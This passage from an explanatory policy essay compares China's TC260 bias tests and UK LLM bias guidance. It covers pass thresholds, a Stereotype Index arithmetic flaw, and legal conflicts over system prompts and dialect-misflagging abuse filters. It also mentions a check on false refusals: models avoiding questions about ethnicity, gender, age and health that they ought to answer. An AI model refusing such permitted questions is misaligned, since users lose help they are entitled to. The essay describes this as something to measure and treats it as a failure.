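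A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, turned this into tests. It lists 31 risks, nine of which are kinds of discriminatory content. A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 on each kind of discrimination, and then test a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

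These tests are mainly about harmful output, since testers judge each answer separately, and they would miss output skew.

The pooled pass mark can also hide discrimination. Suppose 225 of 1,000 sampled questions concern discrimination, and the model answers all the others acceptably. It could give discriminatory answers to 100 of the 225, or 44%, and still reach 90% overall.

The 2024 document included a useful check on false refusals. A model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should decline, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set had to include questions about ethnicity, gender, age and health, so a model that avoided these subjects altogether would fail.

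The same regime also requires a political skew. Services must uphold "core socialist values", so a developer who tried to represent competing political viewpoints equally could break the law.

### The British guidance

The UK Government's *LLM Bias* defines bias as the systematic favouring of certain groups, perspectives or outcomes, which covers both skewed output and gaps in service. It mentions hateful content only as a problem in training data, not as a separate kind of harm. The document is guidance, not law. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 covers discrimination and the Online Safety Act 2023 covers illegal online content.

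Under the guidance, organisations should classify an application's risk and then choose tests and safeguards to match. A public-facing chatbot starts at "high". Open-ended output raises the level by one step, so a literal reading would make almost every public chatbot "critical". Its owner would then need monthly external audits and training to reduce bias, even if the chatbot only answers questions about parking permits.

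From the medium level up, organisations must use a "Bias Score", which compares the numbers of male and female terms in a model's output. It has an implied target of equal shares. The guidance also requires a "Stereotype Index", which it describes as the "squared sum of bias scores". The order of operations matters here. If stories about doctors have a score of +20 and stories about nurses have a score of −20, then

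sum of the squares = 20² + (−20)² = 800
square of the sum = (20 − 20)² = 0

The second version would give a perfect score to a model that portrayed most doctors as men and most nurses as women. The guidance presumably refers to the first version, but an organisation would need to check.

Medium-risk systems must also pass BBQ, the multiple-choice test of social bias. The same guidance warns that models show more bias in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones, so BBQ is a weak test for a chatbot that writes stories or letters.

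UK Government guidance recommends output filters as well as tests for many of these systems. It allows more false positives from the fast classifiers that monitor live traffic, which is risky for dialects that classifiers already misread. It also recommends analysing past outputs for patterns that filters miss, and organisations could use those records to measure output skew.

According to the guidance, fairness measures can conflict. An organisation should record which conflicts it accepted, the limits it set and who approved them. An auditor could check that record without agreeing with the organisation's choice of target.

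### When one duty conflicts with another

A company's hidden system prompt might tell its chatbot to vary the ethnicity of fictional doctors. The British guidance recommends such instructions, while EU law generally neither requires nor forbids them. In a product for a US federal agency, the same instruction could break the neutrality principle, although the company might be able to comply by showing the prompt to users.

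A company can avoid this conflict fairly cheaply by giving different customers different system prompts. Avoiding it would cost more if the company had changed the mix through training, because it might need a second version of the model.

Some debiasing would be a mistake under any of these rules. Wang and colleagues found that debiasing prompts led models to wrongly deny that women were overrepresented in certain occupations. A federal agency could reject such answers as untruthful, and the British guidance warns against debiasing that makes a model less accurate or helpful.

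Under European law, preventing hate could conflict more seriously with treating groups equally. Suppose a company filters abusive messages to its customer service chatbot, but the filter also blocks harmless messages in a dialect associated with an ethnic minority. This could be indirect discrimination, because a rule that looks neutral gives speakers of the dialect worse service.

The company could argue that preventing abuse is a legitimate aim, but it would also have to show that the filter was an appropriate and necessary way to do so. That would be difficult if another filter caught as much abuse with fewer false flags on the dialect. To defend itself, the company would need to have measured the rates of missed abuse and false flags for each group, which hate speech law alone wouldn't have required.
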